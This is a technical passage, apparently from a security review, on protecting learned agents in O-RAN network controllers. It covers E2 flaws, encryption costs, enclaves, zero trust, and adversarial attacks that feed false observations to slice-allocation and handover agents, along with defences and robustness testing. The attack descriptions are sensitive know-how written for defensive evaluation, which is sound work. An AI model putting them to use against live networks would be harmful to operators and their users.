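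Phones can stay connected when E2 fails because the architecture lets base stations work without the controller, although performance may suffer. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the impersonation is the most worrying result. A crash is easy to notice because it leaves the agent with no observations. An xApp in the middle of the traffic could read other applications' data and might alter it unless something checks integrity inside the controller. IPsec on the E2 link would not help if the encrypted tunnel ended at a gateway in front of the impersonated component.

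Public records do not show that these flaws were fixed. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-41628* (2023), the Spanish cybersecurity agency's entry on the message-handling flaw, rates it 7.5 out of 10 and lists the community's G release as affected. Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-28008* (2023), last updated in May 2024, had no information about a fixed version, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2023-41628* (2023) lists no remedy. MITRE's *CVE-2023-42358* (2024), a record from January 2024, describes a denial-of-service flaw in the component that manages E2 connections. It appears to match the access-control finding, though the record does not mention Trend Micro. These databases can miss unannounced fixes, so an operator should ask its supplier whether the product contains the affected code and then test it.

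Similar faults have appeared since. Tenable's *CVE-2024-34045* (2024) describes another crash in the E2 termination component, in the later I release. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-37221* covers a flaw in FlexRIC, a different open-source controller, which also crashes on an unexpected message. Both flaws concern availability, and neither record mentions altered KPIs. They still suggest that message handling is worth testing separately on any controller, whatever its access rules.

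Salim and Lin recommend vetting xApps carefully, granting minimal privileges, designing the network so that it can carry traffic when the controller fails, and inspecting traffic between components with a tool that can interpret O-RAN protocols. Researchers can now report flaws in the specifications and the community's prototype software through a disclosure programme that O-RAN ALLIANCE (2025) described in its March 2025 security update.

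### Encrypting E2 and what it costs

IPsec gives each packet on E2 confidentiality, integrity, proof of its origin and protection against replay. Replay protection matters for an agent because an old report can do harm even if nobody has altered it. If an intruder recorded a cell's KPIs at night and replayed them at rush hour, the figures would be genuine but out of date. The O-RAN specifications require support for IPsec's tunnel mode, which wraps the whole original packet, including its address header, in a new one.

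The best measurements of the cost come from Colosseum, the wireless emulator on which researchers recorded the slice agent's dataset. Groen, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Securing O-RAN Open Interfaces*, connected a base station with up to ten users to a near-real-time controller over a 10 Gbit/s link, with and without IPsec. They split the delay of a packet into four parts:

D = D(queuing) + D(propagation) + D(transmission) + D(processing)

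Encryption does not change propagation delay, and it barely affects queuing delay on a link with spare capacity. It slightly increases transmission delay because IPsec adds at least 57 bytes to each packet. A 62-byte acknowledgement grew to 138 bytes, but the extra bytes took 0.06 µs to send at 10 Gbit/s. The packet's total delay rose from about 61 to 83 µs, so nearly all of the increase came from processing.

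Encryption added at most 50 µs in each direction for packets of up to 1,500 bytes. Groen and colleagues saw no difference with AES-GCM, a cipher mode that can process parts of a packet in parallel. A control cycle crosses E2 twice, once with the observation and once with the command, so encryption adds at most about 100 µs per cycle. That is 1% of the shortest permitted loop (10 ms), 0.04% of the slice agent's 250 ms cycle, and 0.01% of the longest permitted loop (1 s).

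Throughput depends much more on the choice of cipher. In *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN*, Groen, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used the same emulator to measure the maximum rates in the table below. With ten users and updates every 250 ms, E2 carried an average of 3.5 Mbit/s. The last column shows each maximum rate divided by that load.

| Cipher | Maximum encrypted throughput | Base stations at 3.5 Mbit/s each |
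|---|---|---|
| AES-CBC, 256-bit key | 512 Mbit/s | 146 |
| AES-CCM | 573 Mbit/s | 163 |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | 989 Mbit/s | 282 |
| AES-GCM | 1,370 Mbit/s | 391 |

A single base station has ample spare capacity with any of these ciphers. The controller may not, because it terminates the tunnels of every base station it serves, possibly hundreds, and a commercial cell usually has more than ten users. The last column is only a rough guide because the experiment measured traffic leaving one base station, not a controller decrypting traffic from many.

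The processor limits encrypted throughput. As traffic increased, processor load rose about 55 times as steeply with encryption as without it. A newer desktop processor ran the cryptographic benchmarks about 3.5 times as fast as the emulator's servers. Key length made almost no difference, so Groen and colleagues recommend 256-bit keys.

They also suggest sending reports less often, and calculate that an interval of 333 ms would cut E2 traffic by a quarter. But an agent trained on 250 ms data would then receive measurements that cover a longer period and arrive later than in training, so the operator would have to test the policy again.

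These tests included the per-packet authentication code but not the tunnel set-up, which by default happens only every eight hours. Perera, Mackay and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Safe O-RAN*, measured the set-up on an open-source testbed with FlexRIC as the controller. They compared a conventional key exchange with ML-KEM, a standard designed to resist quantum computers. ML-KEM added 3 to 5 ms, and the xApps ran as stably as before. A 5 ms delay is half the length of the fastest control loop, but it occurs only once in about 115,000 of the slice agent's cycles, and the two ends can negotiate a new tunnel before the old one expires.

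ML-KEM protects key exchange. The certificates that identify the two ends use digital signatures, which also need a quantum-resistant replacement. In June 2026, the O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group wrote to the Internet Engineering Task Force to support TLS standards for both (*Liaison statement*, 2026).

IPsec can keep an intruder from altering traffic, but not from cutting the link. It also doesn't protect the data from anyone who controls a base station or the controller, because the data is unencrypted at the ends of the tunnel. Authorisation checks inside the controller add delay on top of IPsec's overhead, and an operator should measure that delay on its own platform with all its xApps running.

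### Logging decisions

Logs can show which component caused an attack, though they rarely stop one. In their 2023 article, Groen and colleagues recommend that the controllers record the control messages each xApp and rApp sends. The O-RAN requirements also call for each log entry to include a timestamp and the identity of the element that produced the event, and for the logs to have encryption, integrity protection and restricted access.

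To investigate a learned agent, the operator needs a log of its control messages, the observation that led to each action, and the version of the policy that chose it. An engineer can then replay the observation through a clean copy of that policy, reproducing any random choice. If the copy chooses a different action, someone may have altered the policy or the command. If it chooses the same action, the engineer should examine the observation. An agent with a 250 ms cycle makes 345,600 decisions per cell each day, so the operator has to decide how long to keep the full record.

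Logging exposes a hostile xApp that uses its own identity to send conflicting commands. It is less effective against a supplier of the controller software, who may be able to alter log entries before they are protected. Sending the entries promptly to a separate system limits later tampering. A false KPI from a legitimate source looks like any other entry in the log.

### Running the model in an enclave

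The controller's software runs on a shared cloud platform, and Groen and colleagues note that the host operating system can read all of the software's memory and storage. A supplier or intruder with that access could read the policy or change its weights while the agent runs, after every signature check has passed. One defence is a hardware-protected enclave, an area of memory that the processor closes to other software, including the operating system.

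Remote attestation lets the operator verify what is inside the enclave before trusting it:

1. As the agent loads, the processor computes a digest of the code and, if the design includes it, the model.
2. The processor signs the digest with a key that is built into the hardware.
3. A separate system compares the digest with the value that the operator approved.
4. If they match, that system releases the keys the agent needs to decrypt its model and identify itself to the controller.

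Perera and colleagues report that the O-RAN ALLIANCE's research group recommends hardware roots of trust and layered remote attestation, because protecting interfaces is not enough. The slice agent could plausibly run in an enclave, since its two hidden layers of 64 neurons need little memory. Its developers would still have to measure whether it meets the deadline inside the enclave.

An enclave protects the policy against the host's software, but the host can prevent it from running. The operator must still trust the processor's manufacturer, and hardware flaws may leak secrets. Observations pass through the host before reaching the enclave, so a compromised host can alter them unless code inside the enclave verifies their origin. The host can also alter commands after they leave the enclave. The enclave will run any backdoor that was already in the policy when the operator approved its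 digest.

### What zero trust requires

Under zero trust, no component gets access merely because it is inside the operator's network. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's March 2025 security update adopts seven zero-trust principles that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2020. They include securing all communication, granting access separately for each session under a dynamic policy, and continuously monitoring every component's condition.

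The slice agent would then be allowed to read only the KPIs it uses and to change slice sizes only in its assigned cells. The permission would expire after a set time, and the operator could withdraw it if attestation failed or the agent's behaviour changed. Repeating every check four times a second may be impractical, so a short-lived token is a sensible compromise. Katsis and colleagues argue that zero trust in a radio network must work at the network's speed, and that existing protections secure individual components but lack a trust model that adapts to new threats.

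The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a maturity model with four stages (Traditional, Initial, Advanced and Optimal). O-RAN ALLIANCE announced in July 2026 that its specifications had reached the Initial stage as of March. This rating applies only to the specifications, not to products or networks that claim to follow them. According to the assessment, contextual information beyond identity is outside the specifications' scope. A rule that suspends an xApp when its commands become erratic would use such information, so operators must write that rule themselves.

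### Official guidance

The Alliance's requirements are the most detailed and recent guidance. By July 2026, the security requirements and the protocol specification had both reached version 15, and the test specification had reached version 13. The new tests mostly cover the fronthaul and certificates; tests for xApps already existed. The first security certification scheme, published at the same time, covers only the radio unit. An operator buying a near-real-time controller therefore cannot yet ask for an equivalent certificate and has to request the individual test results.

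ETSI and the North American body ATIS both published editions of the four main O-RAN security documents in 2025, which gives the requirements more formal standing. European operators can also refer to the ETSI editions.

The best-known government reports on open RAN date from 2022 and 2023. The NIS Cooperation Group, which brings together the European Union's cybersecurity authorities, urged a cautious transition in its May 2022 report. In September 2022, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) published joint security considerations that covered xApps, rApps and machine learning. In May 2023, the governments of Australia, India, Japan and the United States issued the *Open RAN Security Report*, available from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It notes that earlier official reports had traced security issues to the open fronthaul, the cloud platform, the management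 framework and the controllers.

More general advice has appeared since. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enabling Zero Trust for Cellular Networks*, an industry publication from February 2026, extends zero-trust guidance to 4G, 5G and open RAN. CISA's maturity model, last revised in April 2023, applies to any organisation. For an agent that controls slices or handovers, the useful approach is to treat the current O-RAN requirements as the minimum and use the government reports to check the risk assessment for missing suppliers or interfaces.

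### False values from an authenticated source

Authentication does not check whether a report is true. Suppose a base station and the controller share a secret key *k*. The base station sends a report *m* with a tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*), where MAC is a function that nobody can compute without the key. The controller recomputes the tag and accepts the report if the two tags match. This calculation does not use the cell's true load, so anyone who holds the key can produce a valid tag for any *m*, including a false one.

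The specifications also require the near-real-time controller to validate its E2 inputs, which removes impossible values. In the slice agent's 50-PRB cell, for example, the controller could reject a report that the base station had granted 70 PRBs, but this check would not catch a false report of a plausible number.

Suppose the broadband slice needs 36 PRBs, but a compromised distributed unit reports a request for 12 and adjusts the buffer figures to match. If the agent grants 12, its broadband ratio is 12 divided by 12, or 1. If the other slices are satisfied, the reward reaches its maximum of 3 while broadband users get a third of the capacity they need. The log shows perfect performance, and checks of the package signature, the E2 tunnel, the database permissions and the policy running in the enclave would find nothing wrong.

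Phones can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Groen and colleagues give the example of a phone that reports low throughput when its throughput is high. The operator needs evidence from another source to recognise false reports from a legitimate phone or cell.

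## Testing a resource-allocation agent against false observations

The platform's checks can miss false values, so an operator needs to know how much harm those values could do. A robustness test measures this by running a trained agent with accurate observations, then with altered ones, and comparing the service that users receive. For one published agent, the loss ranges from under 1% to 82%, depending on the attack and the measure used.

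### What the test must specify

The tester has to decide how much the attacker knows about the model and which inputs the attacker can alter. Those inputs depend on both the agent's design and the attacker's position. In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) simulated a slice agent that observes free capacity, which slices have requests waiting, and each slice's priority. They argue that an attacker with only a radio cannot alter these figures directly, because the base station keeps them, so they study jamming that corrupts the reward instead. An agent that observes channel quality is more exposed, because phones report it. A test that alters every input at once represents a hostile xApp with write access to the shared data layer, and exaggerates what a phone could do.

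The test also needs a limit on the size of the change. Researchers usually scale all inputs to a common range and require

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i

where δᵢ is the change to input i and ε is the largest permitted change. The same ε can mean very different things in physical units. For the slice agent's downlink buffers, which held up to 185 kilobytes, a limit of 2% of the range allows a change of 3.7 kilobytes. That is 3% of what a broadband user draws in one 250 ms cycle, but about four cycles of traffic for a machine. The tester should therefore translate the limit into kilobytes, decibels or PRBs, and state in how many cycles the attacker may act. Values that the controller's input validation would reject don't belong in the test.

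Average throughput is a poor performance measure for a sliced network because broadband traffic dominates it. Tashman and Cherkaoui instead count violations of each slice's service-level agreement, the performance that the operator has promised. A slice meets its agreement if its average data rate and its served ratio both reach a minimum over the last 20 time slots. The served ratio is

ρ = requests served successfully / requests made

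and the minimum is 95% for the low-delay slice and 85% for broadband. The low-delay slice makes about eight requests in 20 slots, so a single failure lowers ρ to 87.5% and breaks the agreement until that slot leaves the window. Broadband makes about twelve and can absorb one failure. After the attack stopped, broadband also recovered fastest, so a test should continue for some time after the false inputs end.

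A non-learning baseline shows how much of the harm comes from the learned policy. The tester gives the same false inputs to a fixed rule, for example one that divides PRBs in proportion to reported demand. Any method that relies on reported demand will misallocate capacity if the reports are false. If the rule loses 25% of throughput and the agent loses 30%, replacing the agent would help little, and the operator should focus on making the data more reliable. If the rule loses only 5% while the agent loses 30%, the learned policy accounts for most of the loss.

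Finally, the tester should repeat the test with random noise of the same size as the attack. If the agent fails under random noise too, ordinary measurement errors could cause the same failure without any attacker. Suppose an agent scored an allocation by adding up n inputs, each with weight w. An attacker who changes every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by nwε. Random changes of the same size partly cancel out and typically shift it by only √n × wε. The deliberate attack is therefore √n times as strong, which is about 8 times for 60 inputs and 128 times for the 16,384 pixels of a small image. Neural networks are not simple sums, so this is a rough guide.

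### Losses in simulated allocation

*Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, a 2024 conference paper by Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, describes an attack on a resource-allocation xApp in a simulated city network with four base stations and 40 devices. The xApp's agent, trained with PPO on 89 hours of data from Colosseum, observed channel conditions, transmission rates and power, queued data and current allocations. The attacker had complete knowledge of the model and made small, bounded changes to these observations. In the scenario, the false values come from compromised or counterfeit phones and from jammers.

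The study compared a one-step attack with a repeated one that it calls policy infiltration. The table gives data rates in Mbit/s.

| Slice | No attack | One-step attack | Policy infiltration | Reported loss under policy infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 3.39 | 3.01 | 2.36 | 29% |
| Machines | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 22% |
| Low delay | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 40% |

The low-delay slice had the largest relative loss, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of up to 40% lower user data rates. Ergu and colleagues explain that failed allocations delay packets until they expire, which matters most for services such as vehicle safety. The exact percentage is uncertain because the reported rates, 0.05 and 0.03, are rounded to two decimals and fit any loss between 22% and 55%. The 22% loss reported for machines is slightly more than the rounded rates allow. The broadband loss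 is more reliable because it is calculated from larger numbers, and it stayed between 25% and 29% as the number of devices rose from 10 to 40.

The other headline figure is a 77.74% fall in packet delivery, which here means the share of attempts to allocate radio resources that succeeded, not the share of packets delivered. This rate fell from 82.58% to 22.26%. The published figure is 100 minus 22.26, so it measures the fall from a perfect success rate. Measured from the agent's rate before the attack, the fall is 60 percentage points, or 73%, which is still severe.

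The one-step attack reduced the number of successful allocations by 22% and the average reward by 23%, but left the delivery share almost unchanged at 82.01%. The number of attempts must have fallen too, which kept the share steady. A tester who looked only at the delivery share would have passed the agent. Policy infiltration reduced both successful allocations and reward by 82%.

The study did not compare the agent with a fixed allocation rule or the attack with random noise. It therefore shows that this agent can fail badly on false observations, but not that a simpler allocator would have done better or that the attacker needed knowledge of the model to cause the failure.

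*Efficient Adversarial Attacks Against DRL-Based Resource Allocation in Intelligent O-RAN for V2X* (Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024; January 2025 issue) extends the work to networks for connected vehicles, adds a third attack, and measures delay and outages. Policy infiltration increased delay for low-delay services by up to 2.5 ms, or 150%, and outages by up to 30%. The extra delay fell to 1.5 ms in dense traffic. The delivery shares with and without policy infiltration match those in the conference paper to the second decimal, so this journal article does not independently confirm the 77.74% figure.

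The article also describes the attacker's access inconsistently. It presents the work as a white-box study but elsewhere calls the attack black-box or "semi-black box". The method uses the model's internals, so an assessor should treat the results as white-box.

Ergu and colleagues propose four countermeasures and test none of them:

1. Train the agent on falsified inputs, such as manipulated channel-quality reports and false positions.
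2. Set bounds on inputs, compare them with historical data, and harden the model or the signal processing.
3. Check a vehicle's reported position independently, for example by triangulating its radio signal.
4. Extend the research to mixed networks and to systems with several agents.

The position check is the most concrete because it gives the operator evidence outside the vehicle's control, but it protects only one input. Bounds and the controller's own input validation both miss small changes within the normal range, the kind the study used. The fourth item is a research direction and would not protect a network today.

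In December 2025, Ergu and Nguyen published RADAR, a resource-allocation method intended to resist adversarial attacks. *Mitigating ML-Driven Adversarial Attacks on xApps Using Dynamic Defense Mechanisms* (Kakani, Habibi and colleagues, 2025) covers threats to xApps more broadly. A supplier that relies on either should show results for its own agent, including the fixed-rule and random-noise comparisons.

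### An interference classifier and its defence

Researchers have tested defences more thoroughly on xApps that classify interference. In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) built an over-the-air testbed with a base station, a phone, a jammer and a near-real-time controller. If their xApp detects a jammer, the base station adapts its modulation and coding to the interference; otherwise it uses the highest available setting.

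One version of the xApp reads spectrograms, which are images of signal strength across time and frequency. The other reads four key performance indicators (KPIs), including throughput and the share of data blocks with errors. A hostile xApp with full knowledge of the model altered these inputs in the controller's database. Accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% for KPIs. In the live test, throughput fell and block errors rose because the base station no longer responded properly to the jammer.

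Chiejina and colleagues defended the classifier with distillation, which trains one neural network on the output of another. A classifier computes a score zᵢ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the "temperature". For two classes with scores 4 and 0, T = 1 gives probabilities of 98% and 2%, while T = 10 gives 60% and 40%. Distillation then works as follows:

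1. Train a first network, the teacher, at a high temperature, so that its probabilities are less extreme.
2. Train a second network of the same size, the student, at T = 1. Its training loss is 10% error against the true labels and 90% difference from the teacher's probabilities.
3. Install only the student in the xApp.

The teacher's probabilities indicate how close each example is to the boundary between classes. A student trained on them should change its output less abruptly when an input changes slightly. The defence adds no delay in operation because the student is no larger than the original network. Under attack, the distilled models reached 96% accuracy on spectrograms and 98.3% on KPIs, and throughput returned to roughly its normal level.

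Later results were less favourable. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025) attacked the same kind of classifier without knowing its internals. They could observe its inputs and decisions and alter records in the database. The attack was nearly as effective as a white-box one, and it overcame distillation with only a slightly larger change to the inputs.

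Adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data, forced the attacker to make about three times as much extra change as distillation did. Chiejina and colleagues had found adversarial training to be the weaker defence. This was likely because they trained on alterations of a single size, while Gajjar and colleagues used seven sizes and added 10,500 altered examples to 1,500 clean ones. A supplier's statement that it used adversarial training therefore means little unless the supplier also specifies the range of attacks the training covered.

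The 2025 study also tested an rApp that switches cells off to save power. An attacker without knowledge of the model caused the intended wrong decision in up to 69% of attempts, compared with 79% for an attacker who had the model. In an emulated network, switching off two of six capacity cells at a busy time sharply reduced throughput. Both applications are classifiers, and Gajjar and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work.

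### Why accuracy does not predict lost service

An attack's success rate may not reflect the harm it does to users, because an agent often has several good actions, whereas a classifier's answer is either right or wrong. If false observations make the slice agent switch between two allocations that both satisfy every request, the attack success rate could be 100% with no loss to any user. An attack that succeeds in only 5% of cycles could do much more harm if the broadband buffers are nearly full in those cycles.

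The return defined earlier accounts for this difference. Let π be the policy acting on accurate observations and π̃ the same policy acting on false ones. The loss is

J(π) − J(π̃) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, ãₜ) ) ]

where ãₜ is the action taken under attack, V(sₜ) is the return the agent could expect from state sₜ with accurate observations, and Q(sₜ, ãₜ) is the return if it first takes ãₜ and then continues with accurate observations. Each term is the cost of one bad action, including its later effects. The sum runs over the states that occur during the attack, so it includes backlogs that earlier bad actions created. Accuracy ignores both the cost of each error and the way errors change later states.

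A tester can replay a log to count how often false observations change the agent's action. Measuring the resulting loss in return requires a simulator, emulator or testbed that applies the new action and produces the next state, because the log contains only what followed the original action. For example, a log recorded after broadband received 30 physical resource blocks (PRBs) does not show what would have happened if it had received 3.

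Accuracy can be a misleading measure of an attack's effect, even when the target is a classifier that controls a network. In the testbed study, a more elaborate attack reduced throughput slightly less than a simple one because it took longer to alter the newest record. Comparisons between attacks on different xApps are even less reliable. Ergu and colleagues compare their data-rate losses with those in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (Sapavath, Kim and colleagues, 2023) and emphasise that their own attack needed smaller changes. But the earlier attack altered images and the later one altered network measurements, so the limits on the size of those changes are not in comparable units.

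### How far the results apply to a real network

The allocation results come from simulation. The attacks would probably be weaker in practice, because a real jammer or counterfeit phone would have to produce the intended false values through a noisy channel and could not directly change figures stored in the base station. Simulation can also understate harm, because real applications retry failed transfers, which adds load, and other xApps may send conflicting commands. An operator could reduce this uncertainty by repeating the test on an emulator with its other xApps running.

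A white-box attacker has the advantage of knowing the model fully, but a white-box result is only the worst outcome among the attacks that researchers tried. Evidence on distillation casts doubt on the argument by Ergu and colleagues that a model which survives white-box attacks can easily resist weaker attackers. The distilled classifier did well against white-box attacks in 2024, but the black-box attack of 2025 overcame the same type of defence. The comparison is inexact because the limits on changes to the input differed. Gajjar and colleagues suggest that distillation obscures the information an attacker would calculate from the model itself, but that the attacker can still get this information from a substitute trained on the model's decisions. A test should therefore include an attacker with a substitute model as well as one with full access.

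In both papers, Ergu and colleagues attack one pre-trained agent. Reinforcement learning starts from random settings and explores at random, so two training runs with the same data can produce policies with different weaknesses. Lu and colleagues list inconsistent reporting of random seeds, code and evaluation methods among the field's benchmarking problems. To draw a conclusion about a training method, researchers need to train several agents and report the spread of their results. If five agents lose 30% on average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the standard error of that average is about 4.5 points.

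An operator who buys a finished policy only needs to know how that policy responds to false observations, so testing that one policy is enough. The results no longer apply once the supplier retrains the agent, even if the algorithm and training data stay the same.

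## Training a handover agent to withstand false signal measurements

A developer can reduce the harm from false signal measurements by changing how the agent learns. Researchers at Intel Labs tried this in 2024 with an xApp that assigns phones to cells. Under radio interference, robust training raised the data rate of the worst-served users by about 15% compared with an undefended agent, but it gave no guarantee.

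Handover is hard to secure because much of the data used to decide it comes from phones. The signals that phones measure to compare cells are unencrypted and predictable, as *Bridging the Security Gap* (2025) explains, so an impostor can imitate them. A phone may measure a false signal correctly and report it over an encrypted connection, and the base station accepts the report as valid. Running the agent in a hardware enclave would not help, because the report already describes a false signal when it arrives.

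### Assigning phones with a graph

Orhan, Swamy and colleagues (2021), in *Connection Management xAPP for O-RAN RIC*, proposed the original version of this agent. They represent the network as a graph in which cells and phones are nodes and radio links are edges. Each phone reports its RSRP from nearby cells, and the xApp turns each report into an estimate of the link's capacity:

c = log₂(1 + P/N₀)

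Here P is the RSRP, N₀ is the noise power, and c is in bits per second per hertz. If n phones share a cell equally, each gets c/n.

The same error distorts the estimate more when a phone's signal is weak, so phones at the edge of a cell are the easiest to misjudge. If a report understates the signal by half, the estimate falls from 6.7 to 5.7, or 15%, when the true signal is 100 times as strong as the noise. When the true signal only equals the noise, the estimate falls from 1 to about 0.6, or roughly 40%.

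A graph neural network combines these estimates. In each layer, every node mixes its own features with those of its neighbours, so after several layers it holds information from nodes several links away. This way, one trained network can handle different numbers of phones and cells. The mixing also lets a false report from one phone affect decisions about others nearby.

The neural network gives the whole graph a single score, which serves as the Q-value. The agent then connects the phones one at a time:

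1. For each unconnected phone and each cell it could join, score the graph that would result.
2. Add the connection with the highest score.
3. Recalculate the features and repeat until every phone has a cell.

During training, the reward for each connection is the resulting change in a chosen performance measure. Orhan and colleagues considered total throughput, even distribution of phones among cells, and coverage, defined as the 5th-percentile data rate (5% of phones get less). Compared with connecting each phone to the strongest cell, their agent improved throughput by up to 10% and coverage by 45% to 140%, depending on the deployment.

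### How false measurements affected coverage

The 2024 study tested an agent of this type on five simulated deployments, each with 6 cells and 50 devices. With accurate inputs, the agent's coverage rate was 54% higher than that of the strongest-cell rule. The rule reached 0.2 Gbit/s, so the agent reached about 0.31 Gbit/s.

Altering the agent's inputs directly, within a fixed limit, then cut its coverage by about half, to 0.16 Gbit/s, and the agent did worse than the rule it was meant to replace. An attacker needs access inside the controller to do this, for example through a hostile xApp that can write to the shared data layer.

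An attacker with only a radio can interfere with the signals that phones measure. This interference cut coverage by up to 25%, to about 0.23 Gbit/s, which is still above the strongest-cell rule's 0.2 Gbit/s. The smaller effect is plausible because this attacker has to work through the radio channel and cannot set each value freely. However, the strongest-cell rule also relies on RSRP, so an operator should test the rule under the same interference before concluding that either method is safer.

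Total capacity hardly changed under attack, and the capacity model explains why. A cell that divides its time equally delivers the average capacity of its phones' links, however many phones it serves. Suppose two cells serve 10 phones each and every link could carry 3 Gbit/s if the phone had the cell to itself. Each phone gets 0.3 Gbit/s and the total is 6 Gbit/s. If false reports cause the agent to move eight phones from one cell to the other, the numbers change as follows:

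| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phones in each cell | 10 and 10 | 18 and 2 |
| Rate per phone, Gbit/s | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.17 and 1.50 |
| Total, Gbit/s | 6 | 6 |

Eighteen of the 20 users lose 44% of their data rate, but a dashboard displaying only the total data rate shows no change. An operator needs to track the 5th percentile of user data rates and the number of phones in each cell. In a deployment with 50 devices, the 5th percentile depends on the two or three devices with the lowest rates.

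Orhan and colleagues' three measures also exclude handover delays and failures. In *Smooth Handovers via Smoothed Online Learning*, Kalntis, Lutu and colleagues (2025) analysed a week of records from a European operator with about 40 million devices. A handover within 4G and early 5G took a median of about 50 ms, but one to 3G took between 400 and 950 ms. Average user throughput was 37.6% lower in cells with 120 to 140 failed handovers a day than in cells with 20 or fewer. Heavy traffic or poor coverage may cause both failed handovers and low throughput, so the failures may not explain the whole difference. A test with false measurements should still count unnecessary and failed handovers, because an agent could keep its coverage rate steady by constantly moving phones between cells.

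### Changing the observation and not the state

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) developed the theory behind the defence, using a model called the state-adversarial Markov decision process. When the network is in state s, the attacker shows the agent a different observation, ν(s). The agent chooses its action from π(a | ν(s)), but the network responds according to the true state s. The attacker must pick ν(s) from a set B(s) of permitted observations, for example all those within a distance ε of s.

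Suppose a phone is next to cell A, but the agent receives a false report that cell B's signal is stronger. The phone's position and channels have not changed, so if the agent transfers it to B, the phone gets B's weaker signal.

In an ordinary partially observable process, measurement errors occur at random with fixed probabilities. In Zhang and colleagues' model, an attacker instead chooses the permitted error that does the most harm. This model fits interference that affects only the measured signals fairly well, but it fits broad jamming less well because jamming also makes the true channel worse.

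In the model, the attacker's choice depends only on the current state and follows the same rule throughout. The formal results therefore do not cover an attacker who waits for a busy hour or changes tactics after seeing the agent's response.

For a fixed policy, the theory defines the most harmful attacker, and a developer can search for it by training an attacker with reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) uses this idea for defence by alternately training the agent and the attacker.

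An agent that performs well on accurate measurements may perform badly under attack. Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states in which the policy that is best without an attack receives no reward under attack, while a policy that acts at random still receives some. They also prove that sometimes no policy is best in every state when each policy faces its strongest attacker. A handover agent might therefore have to give up some protection for phones in the centre of a cell to protect those at the edge, so a supplier should state which users the agent's training favoured.

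Their main result limits the damage. For every state,

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ α × D, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × R

V is the expected return with accurate observations, and Ṽ is the expected return under the strongest attacker. R is the largest possible reward in absolute value. D is the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted false observation can cause, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (completely different actions).

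The bound is too loose to use as a service guarantee. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 R. Returns lie between −100 R and 100 R, so no attack can reduce the return by more than 200 R, and the bound is informative only if D is below about 1%. A deep Q-network always takes the action with the highest value, so the shift is either 0 or 1 for any pair of observations. The result is still useful as a guide for training an agent to keep its actions the same when its observations change slightly.

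### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer runs the attack while the agent learns. The training program alters some of the observations, the agent acts on them, and the reward depends on what happened in the true state. The agent can thus learn which choices produce good results even when some observations are false.

The method has a mixed record in reinforcement learning. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that early attempts from 2017, which added altered states to the agent's stored experience, brought only limited improvement. Zhang and colleagues found that the method often made training unstable or left agents vulnerable to strong attacks.

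Part of the problem may be that the agent learns conflicting values for the same observation. As the permitted change grows, more observations can come from very different true states. Suppose a report comes half the time from a phone for which cell A is worth 5 and cell B 4, and half the time from one for which A is worth 3 and B 6. The averages are 4 for A and 5 for B, so an agent that learns these averages always picks B, which is wrong for the first phone.

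### Adding a penalty for unstable choices

The alternative keeps the usual training on accurate observations and adds a penalty, or regulariser, to the loss:

loss = ordinary Q-learning error + κ × penalty

The weight κ sets how much stability matters. For a deep Q-network, Zhang and colleagues define the penalty as

Σₛ max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

The sum runs over a batch of states. For each state s, a\* is the best action given the accurate observation, ŝ is a permitted false observation, and c is a small positive margin. The expression in square brackets measures how far a rival action overtakes a\* when the observation is false. This is a hinge loss, which stops falling once a\* leads by at least c.

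In an example with two cells, the accurate report gives cell A a Q-value of 5.0 and cell B a Q-value of 4.0, so a\* is "connect to A". Here c is 0.1. The table shows the Q-values for the most harmful permitted report at three stages of training.

| Stage | Q for A | Q for B | B minus A | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.20 | 4.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Partway | 4.55 | 4.50 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
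| End | 4.80 | 4.30 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

At the start of training, the false report would send the phone to B. Partway through, the agent keeps the phone on A, but A's lead is smaller than c, so training continues to widen it. By the end, A leads by more than 0.1 and the penalty stays at −0.10. Training can then focus on reducing the ordinary error.

To calculate the penalty, the training program must find the most harmful report in B(s). Intel Labs used projected gradient descent, a step-by-step search that moves the report in the most damaging direction and pulls it back whenever it leaves B(s). This search finds a harmful report but may miss the worst one. Convex relaxation instead calculates a limit on the Q-values that holds for every report in B(s), but the limit may be too cautious.

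### What training recovered

In the Intel Labs tests, robust training improved coverage under interference by about 15% compared with no defence, over a range of disturbance sizes. If the interference had cut the rate to 0.23 Gbit/s, a 15% improvement would raise it to about 0.27 Gbit/s, recovering a little under half of the loss. The 15% figure does not cover the attacks that halved coverage by changing the inputs directly.

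The benefit of adversarial training faded under large disturbances, while the agent with the penalty remained robust, probably because it still learned its Q-values from accurate observations. The penalty only constrained the order of the choices, so large disturbances did not distort the agent's estimates of each cell's value.

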